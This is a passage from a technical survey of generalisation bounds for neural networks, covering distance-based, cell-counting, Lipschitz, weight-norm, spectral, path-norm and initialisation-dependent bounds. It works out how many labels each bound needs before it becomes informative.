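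*A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) uses a different argument, but its bound also works best near the linear case. It covers fully connected networks trained for two-class classification with squared loss and vanishingly small gradient descent steps. The bound is informative if a linear model provably generalises well on the same task and the network stays close enough to linear. It was informative on a reduced-resolution version of MNIST, but it grows without limit as training continues, so the user has to stop training early.

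### Comparison with a constant prediction

Squared error has no maximum against which to judge whether a bound is informative. A natural substitute is the loss of a network that ignores its input. With ten classes, a network that gives every class a score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 on every image. At the mean ratio of 1.22, the constructed network's bound is below 0.9 only if its test loss is below about 0.74. A low ratio does not guarantee a test loss that small. A test image perpendicular to all the training images gets ten scores of zero and a loss of 1, so an interpolant of very few images can do worse than the constant prediction even though its bound is tight.

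The comparison is clearer for randomly initialised networks, where the bound is almost certainly worse than the constant prediction. Even at the smallest ratio, 29.2, the bound is below the constant prediction's loss of 0.9 only if the test loss is below 0.031. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 1/2, because some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, and the loss is then smallest when both score 0.5. The network could therefore misclassify on average only about one of the 20 test images. Equilbey's MNIST network was only 95% accurate even when trained on 20,000 images, and the networks here are trained on at most 200.

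A misclassified image has a squared loss of at least 1/2, so the share of misclassified images (the 0–1 loss) is at most twice the average squared loss. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the squared-loss bound must be below 0.45 to guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

### The need for test labels

Like Equilbey's cell bound, this bound requires the label of every test image, so it cannot replace a test. The result covers only the 20 chosen test images, and extending it to new images would need a further argument about sampling.

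A valid bound that assumes the worst possible label at each test image doesn't need the test labels, but it can never guarantee a lower error than the constant prediction, however close the training images are. This is because, for any output, the squared distances to the ten label vectors average at least 0.9, so the largest is at least 0.9. A guarantee that doesn't use the test labels needs an assumption that connects labels to inputs, such as that class probabilities change slowly with distance.

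## How many labels a distance bound needs as dimension grows

Even if class probabilities change slowly with distance, a distance bound is informative only when most inputs have a labelled point nearby. The number of labels needed for this can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

The covering number of a set at radius r is the smallest number of points needed so that every point in the set is within r of at least one of them. The k-centre problem instead fixes the number of points and minimises the radius.

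If distances in the d-dimensional unit cube are measured in the maximum norm, the inputs within 1/4 of a labelled point fill at most a cube of side 1/2. Four squares of side 1/2 cover the unit square, and 2^d cubes of side 1/2 cover the d-dimensional unit cube. Fewer cannot, because each has volume 2^(−d). The covering number at radius 1/4 is therefore 2^d, which is 1,024 in 10 dimensions and about a million in 20. Euclidean distances are never smaller than maximum-norm distances, so a Euclidean cover of the same radius needs at least as many points.

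By the same volume argument, the covering radius of the cube with m labels is at least m^(−1/d)/2, so a few labels achieve little when d is large. A single label at the centre gives a radius of 0.5. With 200 labels, the radius is still at least 0.29 in 10 dimensions and 0.497 in 784 dimensions. If the inputs fill the cube evenly, using the mean distance instead hardly helps, because it is at least d/(d + 1) times the same lower bound, or 0.27 for 200 labels in 10 dimensions.

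### Counting cells instead of measuring distances

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, use covering numbers to bound the expected loss on new data. They cut the space of labelled examples, each an input together with its label, into K cells. A training algorithm is robust in their sense if the loss of a training example differs by at most ε from the loss of any other example in its cell. If the m training examples are independent draws and the loss lies between 0 and L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

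|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + L √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m)

Covering the input space with balls of radius γ/2 gives cells of diameter at most γ. Each cell needs one copy per class, so the total number of cells, K, is the number of classes, C, times the covering number (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). If the loss has Lipschitz constant λ, then ε = λγ.

For neural networks, Xu and Mannor use a power of the weight sum as the Lipschitz constant, which is valid for the maximum norm they use to measure distances. Their formula for regression omits the change in the label within a cell, which can add γ to the difference in loss. Classification avoids this problem because each cell contains only one label.

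The proof bounds two sources of error. The first is that losses within a cell can differ, by at most ε. The second is that the share of training examples in a cell can differ from the cell's true probability, which adds an error of at most L times the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. That sum is twice the largest amount by which the share of training examples in any union of cells exceeds the union's true probability. There are 2^K unions, so the earlier argument for a class of N networks, with N = 2^K, gives the second term of the bound.

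With L = 1 and 95% confidence, the second term stays below 1 for at most ten cells with 20 labels and at most 139 cells with 200. These figures hold only if K is chosen before seeing the data. When K and ε both depend on the sample, Xu and Mannor replace 1/δ with K(K + 1)/δ, which lowers the limit with 20 labels to five cells.

Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. Suppose there are two classes, the inputs lie in the unit cube, λ = 2 and the training loss is zero. With the best grid of equal cells, an informative bound requires:

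| Dimensions | Cells along each side | Cells in total | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 202 |
| 3 | 3 | 54 | 728 |
| 5 | 3 | 486 | 6,118 |
| 10 | 3 | 118,098 | 1.5 million |
| 20 | 3 | 7 billion | 87 billion |

Xu and Mannor's definition also requires a partition that does not depend on the training set. Without this condition, the theorem would be false. For a network that has memorised random labels, one cell could contain the training examples and another everything else. All losses in the first cell would be zero and the second would contain no training example, so the network would count as robust with K = 2 and ε = 0, even though it is wrong on half of all new inputs.

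### How this differs from comparing with the nearest labelled point

The core-set theorem uses the distances between points in the pool instead of a count of cells, and its confidence term depends on n rather than m. If the pool fills only a small part of the input space, the covering radius is small, whereas Xu and Mannor's K still includes every empty cell. The core-set theorem also allows the learner to choose which points to label, while Xu and Mannor's bound requires a random sample.

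In return, Xu and Mannor's bound does not require class probabilities to change slowly or the loss to be zero on labels that did not come up. An example with a different label belongs to a different cell, and the bound's second term allows for cells the sample missed. In Equilbey's coin-flip example, where the core-set formula gave a value far below the true loss, Xu and Mannor's bound is 2.96 (with K = 2 and m = 1), which is correct but vacuous.

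Later work reduces how much empty cells loosen the bound. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) derives a bound that adapts to the training sample and reports that it was exponentially better than the original in simulations. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that this improves only the statistical term and leaves the role of ε unchanged. A large Lipschitz constant therefore still makes the bound vacuous.

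The graph bound of Vasileiou and colleagues also comes from this framework, and its N groups of nodes are the cells of a cover. They extend Xu and Mannor's argument to dependent examples and point out that the result applies to any classification task, not just graphs. Their condition is stricter, because the losses of any two examples in a cell must be close, whether or not one of them is a training example. Their bound also needs more labels. For a fixed graph, the main statistical term scales like N^(3/2)/√m, compared with √(K/m) for independent examples, so the number of labels must grow like the cube of the covering number, which is 8^d if the covering number is 2^d.

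### Classifiers with a small Lipschitz constant

Another approach restricts the classifier instead of counting cells. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, assign points to two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of a function f. They require f to have the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 at every labelled point. Among all such functions, they choose one with the smallest Lipschitz constant.

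If the closest labelled points of opposite classes are Δ apart, that constant is at least 2/Δ. One function that achieves it is

f(x) = (distance to the nearest −1 point − distance to the nearest +1 point) / Δ

Its sign is the nearest-neighbour rule's prediction, so the rule is a large-margin classifier even though it involves no explicit search for a smooth function.

Their bound on the expected loss with m labels is the training loss, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, plus √(8 ln(2/δ)/m). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term alone exceeds 1 with fewer than 30 labels, so the bound is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. For functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on the d-dimensional unit cube, the complexity term shrinks like m^(−1/d) when d is at least 3, which is slower in higher dimensions.

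Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that when two random samples of m inputs are paired to make the total distance as small as possible, the average distance within pairs equals the largest difference between the two sample means of any 1-Lipschitz function. In d dimensions this distance shrinks only like m^(−1/d), so halving it in 10 dimensions takes 1,024 times as many points. Half its expected value is a lower limit on the Rademacher complexity, so a sharper calculation of the complexity cannot improve this rate.

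*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) bounds the 0–1 loss directly using a different measure of complexity, the doubling dimension. A space has doubling dimension d if any ball in it can be covered by 2^d balls of half the radius. This definition uses only distances, so it also applies to strings of text compared by the number of edits between them.

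Let κ be the Lipschitz constant of f, fixed in advance. The proof counts how many points such functions can label in every possible way with values of at least 1/16 in size. Any two of these points must be at least 1/(8κ) apart, and a space of limited diameter has room for at most D = (16κ × diameter)^d of them. If f fits all m labels with size at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

probability of error ≤ (2/m) × (D log₂(34em/D) log₂(578m) + log₂(4/δ))

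where e is 2.718. This bound shrinks almost like 1/m in any dimension, but only after the number of labels passes a threshold of order (κ × diameter)^d. The exponential dependence has moved from the rate to the threshold, which does not help a learner with 20 labels.

The constants are also large. Even with D = 1, the bound requires about 600 labels to be informative at 95% confidence. If the data are one-dimensional and the two classes are separated by half the diameter, then κ = 4/diameter and D = 64, and the bound requires about 51,000 labels.

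### Why no method avoids the exponential dependence

Although these bounds are loose, a short argument shows that a better proof or training method cannot greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the only assumption is that class probabilities have a known Lipschitz constant.

Place the inputs at the corners of the unit cube, all equally common, and let a fair coin decide the label of each corner once and for all. Any two corners are at least 1 apart, so class probabilities of 0 and 1 at the corners are compatible with μ = 1. A learner may choose which m corners to label and may know everything about the distribution of inputs. It still has no information about the remaining 2^d − m corners, so it is wrong on half of them on average. Its expected 0–1 loss is at least

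½ (1 − m/2^d)

With 200 labels, this average error is 0.40 in 10 dimensions and 0.4999 in 20. Some assignment of labels is at least as bad as the average, so every method, including any neural network, has at least this error on some problem with noise-free labels. For a larger whole number μ, a grid with spacing 1/μ has (μ + 1)^d points, and the same argument applies with that number in place of 2^d. Gottlieb and colleagues state a similar limit for the nearest-neighbour rule.

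The same pattern holds for noisy labels and large samples. *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over the cube, no estimator of Lipschitz class probabilities can guarantee a largest error below order (ln m/m)^(1/(d+2)). A poor estimate of the probabilities need not change the predicted class, so this result does not by itself limit classification.

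The upper bound in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* on classification error above the best achievable shrinks like m^(−1/(d+2)) with m labels in d dimensions, if nothing limits how often the class probabilities come close to 1/2. The paper's later version, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007), credits Yang with the optimal rate in this case. Halving the bound in 10 dimensions takes 4,096 times as many labels. A margin condition, which makes inputs with class probabilities near 1/2 rare, can lower this factor to about 90, but the exponent still depends on d. The same is true of the lower bounds in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025), which assume limits on the shape of the boundary between the classes instead of on the class probabilities.

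All these lower bounds concern the worst labelling that the assumptions allow. A bound that assumes only a value for μ must hold even when the labels are coin flips, so it cannot be informative unless the number of labels is comparable to the covering number. Real image labels are not random in this way, and networks often learn them from far fewer examples.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

The usual reply is that real inputs do not fill the cube. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise. If the inputs lie on a curve of length 1, two well-placed labels are enough for a covering radius of 1/4, however many coordinates each input has.

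Several theorems confirm that this intrinsic dimension can replace the number of coordinates. Gottlieb and colleagues' bound already uses the doubling dimension of the data. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that rates for estimating class probabilities depend on the dimension of the surface containing the inputs. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) covers data that lie only approximately on a low-dimensional set, and shows that the complexity of Lipschitz functions depends only on the set's dimension and on how much the data must be distorted to fit the set.

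The constants can still depend on the number of coordinates. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) notes that constants in such bounds may grow exponentially with that number. It obtains polynomial growth by assuming that the inputs have a bounded density. Inputs confined to a surface inside pixel space have no density there, so this improvement does not cover the case where intrinsic dimension matters most.

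Low intrinsic dimension reduces the label requirement without making it small. In the earlier table, three dimensions already took 728 labels.

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) studies how gradient descent interacts with the shape of the data in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. Gradient descent with step size η tends to overshoot where the curvature of the training loss exceeds 2/η, so the analysis covers every network whose curvature is below that limit. If the inputs lie on a union of k-dimensional balls, the gap between expected and training loss with m labels is at most of order m^(−1/(2k+4)), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates, but halving the bound still takes 64 times as many labels for k = 1 and about 17 million times as many for k = 10.

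The proof depends on how many data points each ReLU is active on. A ReLU that is active on a large share of the data strongly affects the curvature, which limits its weights. One that is active on a single point can have large weights with little effect on the curvature, so it can memorise that point's label. The room for memorisation therefore depends on how easily a hyperplane can separate a few points from the rest.

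This is different from having a low dimension. A circle is one-dimensional, but a straight line can separate any one of its points from all the others. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most one hidden neuron per point can fit arbitrary labels on a circle or a sphere, with a curvature only slightly above 1 when m is large. The curvature limit therefore does not prevent memorisation on these shapes unless the step size is about 2 or more. The circle is an easy case for a distance bound, because its covering number grows only in proportion to 1/r. Memorising conflicting labels would instead require a steeper function, and so a larger λ.

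### Features learned from other labels

Measuring distances between learned features can also reduce the covering number. If a feature map sends each of ten classes into its own tight cluster, one label per cluster brings the covering radius close to zero, however many pixels the images have. Whether ten labels then give a guarantee depends on how the features were learned.

If training used the same ten labels, the clusters are not evidence of generalisation, because a flexible network can pull labelled points of the same class together even when the labels are random. Cells drawn around such clusters also depend on the sample, which Xu and Mannor's theorem does not allow.

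Features learned from other labelled images avoid this error, because they are fixed before the new labels arrive. The bound is then valid, but it does not explain learning from ten labels alone, since the earlier labels produced the clusters. In Equilbey's MNIST tests, such features also only slightly reduced the share of the pool that needs labels.

Xu and Mannor's bound needs many labels even when the features are perfect. Nobody knows in advance which label belongs to which cluster, so the partition needs a cell for each of the 100 combinations of cluster and label. Keeping the bound's second term below 1 then takes 145 labelled examples drawn at random, although one label from each of the ten clusters would be enough to label them all correctly.

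Learning features without labels removes the circularity. But clusters of similar inputs may not match the classes, and unlabelled data cannot show whether class probabilities change slowly between neighbouring features.

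## Weight-norm bounds that hold for a whole class of networks

A weight-norm bound is a uniform convergence bound for the class of all networks whose weight norms are below a fixed limit. It does not require a labelled example near each test input or any assumption about how class probabilities change between inputs, and the inputs may have thousands of dimensions as long as their length is bounded. However, the bound shrinks only as the number of labelled examples, m, grows, so adding unlabelled data does not tighten it.

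### Rademacher complexity and the margin bound

To calculate the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, take m inputs, flip a fair coin for each to get a sign ε_i of +1 or −1, and find the function f in the class that matches the signs best:

complexity = average over the signs of the largest value of (1/m) Σ ε_i f(x_i)

A single fixed function has complexity zero because the random signs average out. For losses between 0 and 1, a class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones has complexity 1/2, because the best-matching pattern has a 1 wherever the sign is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

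The proof that relates Rademacher complexity to generalisation uses an imaginary second sample of m examples, whose average loss stands in for the expected loss. Both samples have the same distribution, so swapping a pair of corresponding examples makes no difference on average and only reverses the sign of one difference in loss. The largest gap between expected and training loss in the class is therefore, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity. Replacing one training example changes this largest gap by at most 1/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is close to its average with high probability.

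The 0–1 loss jumps, so the argument uses a ramp loss instead. The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or less, 0 if the margin is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant in the margin is 1/γ. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from the standard result, which holds for every network in the class at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

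expected 0–1 loss ≤ average ramp loss on the sample + 2 × complexity of the ramp losses + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The bound is stated with ln(1/δ), but the usual proof applies the concentration step twice and so needs ln(2/δ). The ramp loss on the sample is at most the share of labelled points with a margin below γ. For two classes, the complexity of the ramp losses is at most that of the margins divided by γ. At 95% confidence and 20 labels, the last term alone is 0.91. If the complexity bound holds for every possible sample, the last term shrinks to the usual √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)), which is 0.27.

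### A linear classifier with 50 and 50,000 labels

Let a linear classifier give two classes the scores w·x/2 and −w·x/2, so that the margin is w·x or −w·x, depending on the label. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ ε_i x_i, so the complexity is M/m times the average length of that sum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average and the average squared length is at most mB². The complexity is therefore at most MB/√m, and

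expected 0–1 loss ≤ share of labelled points with margin below γ + 2MB / (γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

The number of weights does not appear. If B = 1 and every labelled point has a margin of at least γ, the ratio γ/M is a guaranteed distance between the labelled points and the decision boundary. At 95% confidence the bound is:

| Labels m | Distance to the boundary 0.2 | Distance to the boundary 1 |
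|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.51 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 50,000 | 0.050 | 0.014 |

With 50 labels and a distance of 0.2, the complexity term is 1.41 and the confidence term is 0.17. At that distance, the bound drops below 1 and becomes informative at 126 labels. The largest possible distance is 1, which inputs of length at most 1 can reach only if all labelled points of a class coincide. Even then, the bound drops below 1 only with 11 or more labels.

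M and γ must be fixed before seeing the data. A common remedy is to apply the bound for M = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with failure probability δ/(M(M + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, and the bound loosens only by a logarithm of M inside the last term.

### From the number of weights to their size

Earlier theory suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that a large network can do with fewer if its weights are small and it fits the training data with a small squared error. The relevant quantity is the weight sum α, and the neurons are sigmoids, whose output rises smoothly between two limits. For D layers and d input dimensions, the conference version, Bartlett (1996), gives a complexity term of order

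(cα)^(D(D+1)/2) × √(ln d / m)

with a constant c and further logarithmic factors. Even with c = 1 and those factors ignored, a two-layer network with α = 2 and 784 inputs needs more than 426 labels to bring this term below 1. With five layers the power of α is 2¹⁵, and the requirement rises to about 7 billion.

Later proofs replaced this exponent with a product over layers. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds the complexity of a network by that of its first D − 1 layers, then removes the next layer in the same way until only the inputs remain. Each removal multiplies the bound by the layer's Frobenius norm and by 2 for the ReLU, so the result is of order 2^D B × (product of Frobenius norms) / √m.

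Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduce the factor 2^D to about √D. They apply an exponential function before removing the layers and take a logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where they add up to D ln 2 instead of multiplying to 2^D. For networks with one output, the complexity is at most

B (√(2D ln 2) + 1) × (product of Frobenius norms) / √m

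For ten layers the factor in brackets is 4.7, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 before. The bound does not depend on width because, for a fixed Frobenius norm, a layer matches random signs best when a single neuron has all the weight, so adding neurons does not help.

The same technique works for weight sums, with inputs measured in the maximum norm. The complexity is then of order √(D + ln d) times the product of the layers' weight sums, so five layers with α = 2 contribute a factor of 2⁵ instead of 2¹⁵.

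Weight-norm bounds are of limited use with few labels, even when the norms are as small as possible. On inputs of length at most B, a network can reach margin γ only if the product of its layers' Frobenius norms is at least γ/B. The bound of Golowich and colleagues therefore needs at least 43 labels to be informative for two layers and 114 for ten, whatever the trained weights are. Realistic norms are much larger. A layer that passes 100 inputs on unchanged, for example, has Frobenius norm 10. With three layers of that norm, B = 1 and γ = 10, the bound is 43 at 200 labels and becomes informative only at about 371,000 labels.

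Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, explain why bounds based on Frobenius norms require many labels for deep networks. If a layer preserves lengths in r directions and discards the rest, its spectral norm is 1 but its Frobenius norm is √r. (In this section, r is a layer's rank, the number of independent directions in its output, not the covering radius.) With D such layers, the required number of labels grows like r^D, which is 100,000 for five layers of rank 10, even though no layer increases the distance between any two inputs.

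Golowich and colleagues also question whether the bound should depend on depth at all. If the product of the norms is fixed, following a single ReLU neuron with any number of one-neuron layers adds no new functions, so the complexity should not grow. They prove a bound without any explicit depth, but Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, notes that this bound shrinks more slowly with the number of samples m. It scales as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

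Width still matters when the smaller spectral norm is used instead. Golowich and colleagues prove that the complexity of networks with bounded spectral norms can be at least of order B√(width/m) times the product of those norms. A layer with a spectral norm of 1 can pass on 100 independent signals at full strength, and each can help match the random signs.

### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky keep the product of spectral norms and add a correction for the number of neurons that a layer uses. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i. For each neuron in the layer, take the Euclidean distance between its input weights and some reference weights chosen before training, and let t_i be the sum of these distances. The spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

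R = s₁ s₂ … s_D × (Σ (t_i / s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2)

and, with W the largest width, the bound is

expected 0–1 loss ≤ share of labelled points with margin at most γ + order of [B R ln W / (γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ) / m)]

up to further logarithmic factors.

The product s₁ s₂ … s_D is the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and dividing by γ removes the effect of scaling up all the scores. The ratio t_i/s_i is larger when the weight is spread over more neurons. With zero as the reference, it is 1.4 for the layer from the earlier example, with weights (3, 0) and (4, 5), and 100 for a layer that passes 100 inputs on unchanged. Three such layers give R = 3^(3/2) × 100 ≈ 520.

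If the reference is instead the identity, as the paper suggests for residual networks, t_i is zero for such layers and R is zero. This is reasonable, because training cannot overfit when the class contains only one network. The initial weights are another possible reference.

Golowich and colleagues point out that, with zero as the reference, t_i/s_i is never below 1, so R is at least D^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms. The margin can't exceed √2 B times the same product. Even if all hidden constants were 1, the complexity term would therefore be at least D^(3/2) ln W / √(2m). At a width of 784, getting this lower limit below 1 takes at least about 600 labels for three layers and about 22,000 for ten.

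Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the bound to compare tasks rather than to calculate a guarantee. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar in both cases, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed that growth. By the same measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

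### Path norms

Products of weight sums have the same weakness as products of spectral norms. They can be large even if large weights in different layers are never on the same path through the network. Suppose one hidden neuron has input weight 100 and output weight 0, and another has input weight 0 and output weight 100. The network always outputs zero, but the product of its weight sums is 10,000.

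The path norm avoids this. It is the sum, over every route from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along that route. Both routes in the example contain a zero, so the path norm is 0. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change a norm product a great deal but leaves the path norm unchanged. For a network with one output and no biases, the path norm never exceeds the product of weight sums, and both are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for maximum-norm distances.

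There is no need to list the routes. Replace every weight with its absolute value and every max-pooling step with a sum, feed in an input of ones, and add up the outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that this works for networks with pooling and with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers. They also prove a bound on the gap between expected and training loss, averaged over samples:

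average gap ≤ (4σ/m) × (Lipschitz constant of the loss) × A × (largest path norm in the class)

Here σ/m is roughly the largest entry of an input divided by √m, and A grows like the square root of the depth. The theorem does not require the loss to be bounded and applies to cross-entropy, whose Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores is √2.

For ResNet18 trained on 1.27 million ImageNet images, the factor (4σ/m)A is at most 0.088, so the bound is of order 1 only if the path norm is below about 10. But the measured path norm was 1.3 × 10³⁰, and for networks with 34 to 152 layers it was too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

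Much of the path norm's size comes from the number of routes. For ResNet18, the square root of the sum of squared route products was only 250, which together with the path norm implies that the network has at least 10⁵⁵ routes. Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on smaller norms like this one. They also removed small weights in 19 rounds of pruning and retraining, which lowered the path norm to about 10¹⁷. In the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original, so much of the path norm was not needed for accuracy. However, a path norm of 10¹⁷ is still far too large to give a useful bound.

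No choice of weights would make this bound informative for ResNet18 with a few hundred labels. The difference between two scores can't exceed the path norm times the largest input entry, so a network can reach margin γ only if its path norm is large enough. Even at the smallest path norm that allows this margin, the bound on the 0–1 loss is at least 5 with 200 labels, and it falls below 1 only with more than 5,000.

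Gonon and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to the assumption that every route is active at once, and they would prefer a bound based on the average slope over the inputs. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023) state such a bound in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. It depends on the average squared slope of the scores and the size of the scores' mean, and it assumes that the inputs follow a distribution, such as a Gaussian, under which a function with small slopes can't vary much.

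The theorem is false as stated if the inputs have three or more dimensions. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a network outputs zero everywhere except for a narrow spike at each training point, which raises the score of the observed label. In d dimensions, a spike of radius s has slope of order 1/s but covers a share of the inputs of order s^d, so it contributes order s^(d−2) to the average squared slope, which vanishes as s shrinks. The network then has full margins on the training set but is wrong on half of all new inputs. With 10,000 labels and narrow enough spikes, the theorem's bound is about 0.04. A small average slope therefore does not rule out memorisation, whereas limits on the weights or on the largest slope at least restrict how narrow a spike can be.

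### Distance from initialisation

In a wide network, the random initial weights account for most of the weight norm after training. Suppose a network has d-dimensional inputs of Euclidean norm 1, one hidden layer of h ReLUs, and one output. A standard initialisation gives each hidden weight a variance of 2/d and each output weight a variance of 2/h. The hidden layer's initial Frobenius norm is then about √(2h), or 724 for 262,144 neurons.

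To raise the score of one input by 1, a gradient step moves each active neuron's weights along the input, in proportion to that neuron's output weight. About half of the neurons are active, so the squares of their output weights add up to about 1 at any width. The total movement required is therefore also about 1, and in a wide network each neuron moves so little that hardly any switch on or off. Fitting many examples takes more movement, but the distance from the start need not grow with the width.

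A bound can use this by centring the class of networks on the initial weights. This is as valid as centring it on zero, because the initial weights don't depend on the data. For a linear classifier with one score, the change of centre doesn't loosen the bound. If w lies within distance M of a fixed starting point, the starting point contributes the same amount for every w and cancels when the signs are averaged.

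Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, prove that this does not carry over to vector-valued predictors. In such a predictor, a matrix V maps the input to several scores, and a fixed Lipschitz function, such as a loss, combines them into one number. Let V lie within Frobenius distance M of a starting matrix V₀, and let the inputs have length at most 1. With a single score, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of M²/ε² examples. With many scores and V₀ = 0, it can take on the order of 2^(M²/ε²), up to constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 100 and 2¹⁰⁰. If V₀ is not zero, no bound on the number of examples can be independent of the dimensions of V, even if the spectral norm of V₀ is very small.

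A construction with m inputs shows how the starting matrix causes this. V₀ sends each input to its own small vector, which identifies the input. The change V − V₀ adds a second vector, which is the same for all inputs but different for each of the 2^m possible labellings. The function f receives both vectors, so it can return the right label for every combination of input and labelling. These combinations are a fixed distance apart, so f can be Lipschitz. The class can therefore fit any labels on any number of inputs, even though V − V₀ always has the same small norm.

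The construction needs at least 2^m outputs, so it does not rule out useful bounds for a network with ten class scores. It does show that a small distance from initialisation is not enough by itself, and that a proof must also use the number of outputs or the structure of f. Magen and Shamir use the structure of f for networks with one hidden layer. If the activation function acts on each neuron separately and is smooth, which the ReLU is not, the complexity depends only on the norms and not on the width.

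### Shallow networks with an informative bound

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the distance from initialisation with the path norm. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they multiply the distance each hidden neuron has moved by its absolute output weight and add up the products:

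κ = Σ |v_j| × ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖

Here w_j⁰ and w_j are the initial and final input weights of neuron j, and v_j is its output weight. In the example with 262,144 neurons, raising one score by 1 gives a κ of about 1, while the ordinary path norm is about 800.

κ can also be much smaller than the product of Frobenius norms that earlier bounds used. If 10,000 neurons have output weights of 0.01 and only one of them moves, by a distance of 1, then κ is 0.01 and the product is 1. The output weights themselves stay in the bound through their ordinary norm, because training changes them by an amount close to that norm.

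The proof separates neurons that barely moved from the others. It groups the others by how far they moved, doubling the maximum distance from one group to the next, and bounds the complexity of each group. Combining the groups and neurons adds only a logarithmic dependence on the width. The activation can be any Lipschitz function, including the ReLU. Besides κ, the bound contains a term for the functions the output layer can compute from the initial hidden neurons, and a confidence term.

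Lei and Xie calculated the bound with all its constants for two binary classification tasks. The first was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and 64 to 262,144 hidden neurons. The second was to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images and up to 131,072 neurons. The bound on the gap between expected and training loss stayed below 1 at every width, even for networks with more than 200 million weights. None of the earlier bounds in the comparison stayed below 1 in every setting.

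This is real progress, but a bound below 1 is a weak standard for two classes, because random guessing has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.5. Training also stopped early, which tends to keep κ small. It ended as soon as the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through MNIST or 50 through CIFAR-10.

The result does not extend to small samples. To hold for all norms at once, the bound rounds each norm up, so κ enters as κ + 1. Even if training changed nothing and the output weights were zero, the bound would be at least 13.6/√m at 95% confidence. This minimum is 3.0 for 20 labels and 1.4 for 100, and it drops below 1 only at 185 labels.

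This minimum leaves out a term that grows when the inputs point in similar directions. If half of the inputs' squared length lies along one common direction, which is plausible for images whose pixels are never negative, even the narrowest network needs about 600 labels. With the norms fixed, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so a value of 0.5 at 13,007 labels would be 4.0 at 200.

Smaller constants might reduce these numbers, but the dependence on the norms can be improved only a little. Lei and Xie prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose hidden weights stay within a given Frobenius distance of their initial values. It matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor when this distance is clearly larger than the smallest initial norm of any neuron.

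### Bounds based on rank

Ledent and colleagues instead use the fact that the weight matrices of trained deep networks tend to have approximately low rank. A 784 × 784 matrix has 614,656 entries, but if its rank is 10, about 15,700 numbers are enough to describe it.

Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, is one source of this tendency. In a network of D layers without ReLUs, penalising that sum is equivalent to penalising the sum of the overall map's singular values (the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions), each raised to the power 2/D. With two layers, this is the sum of the singular values themselves. As D grows, each nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the map's rank.

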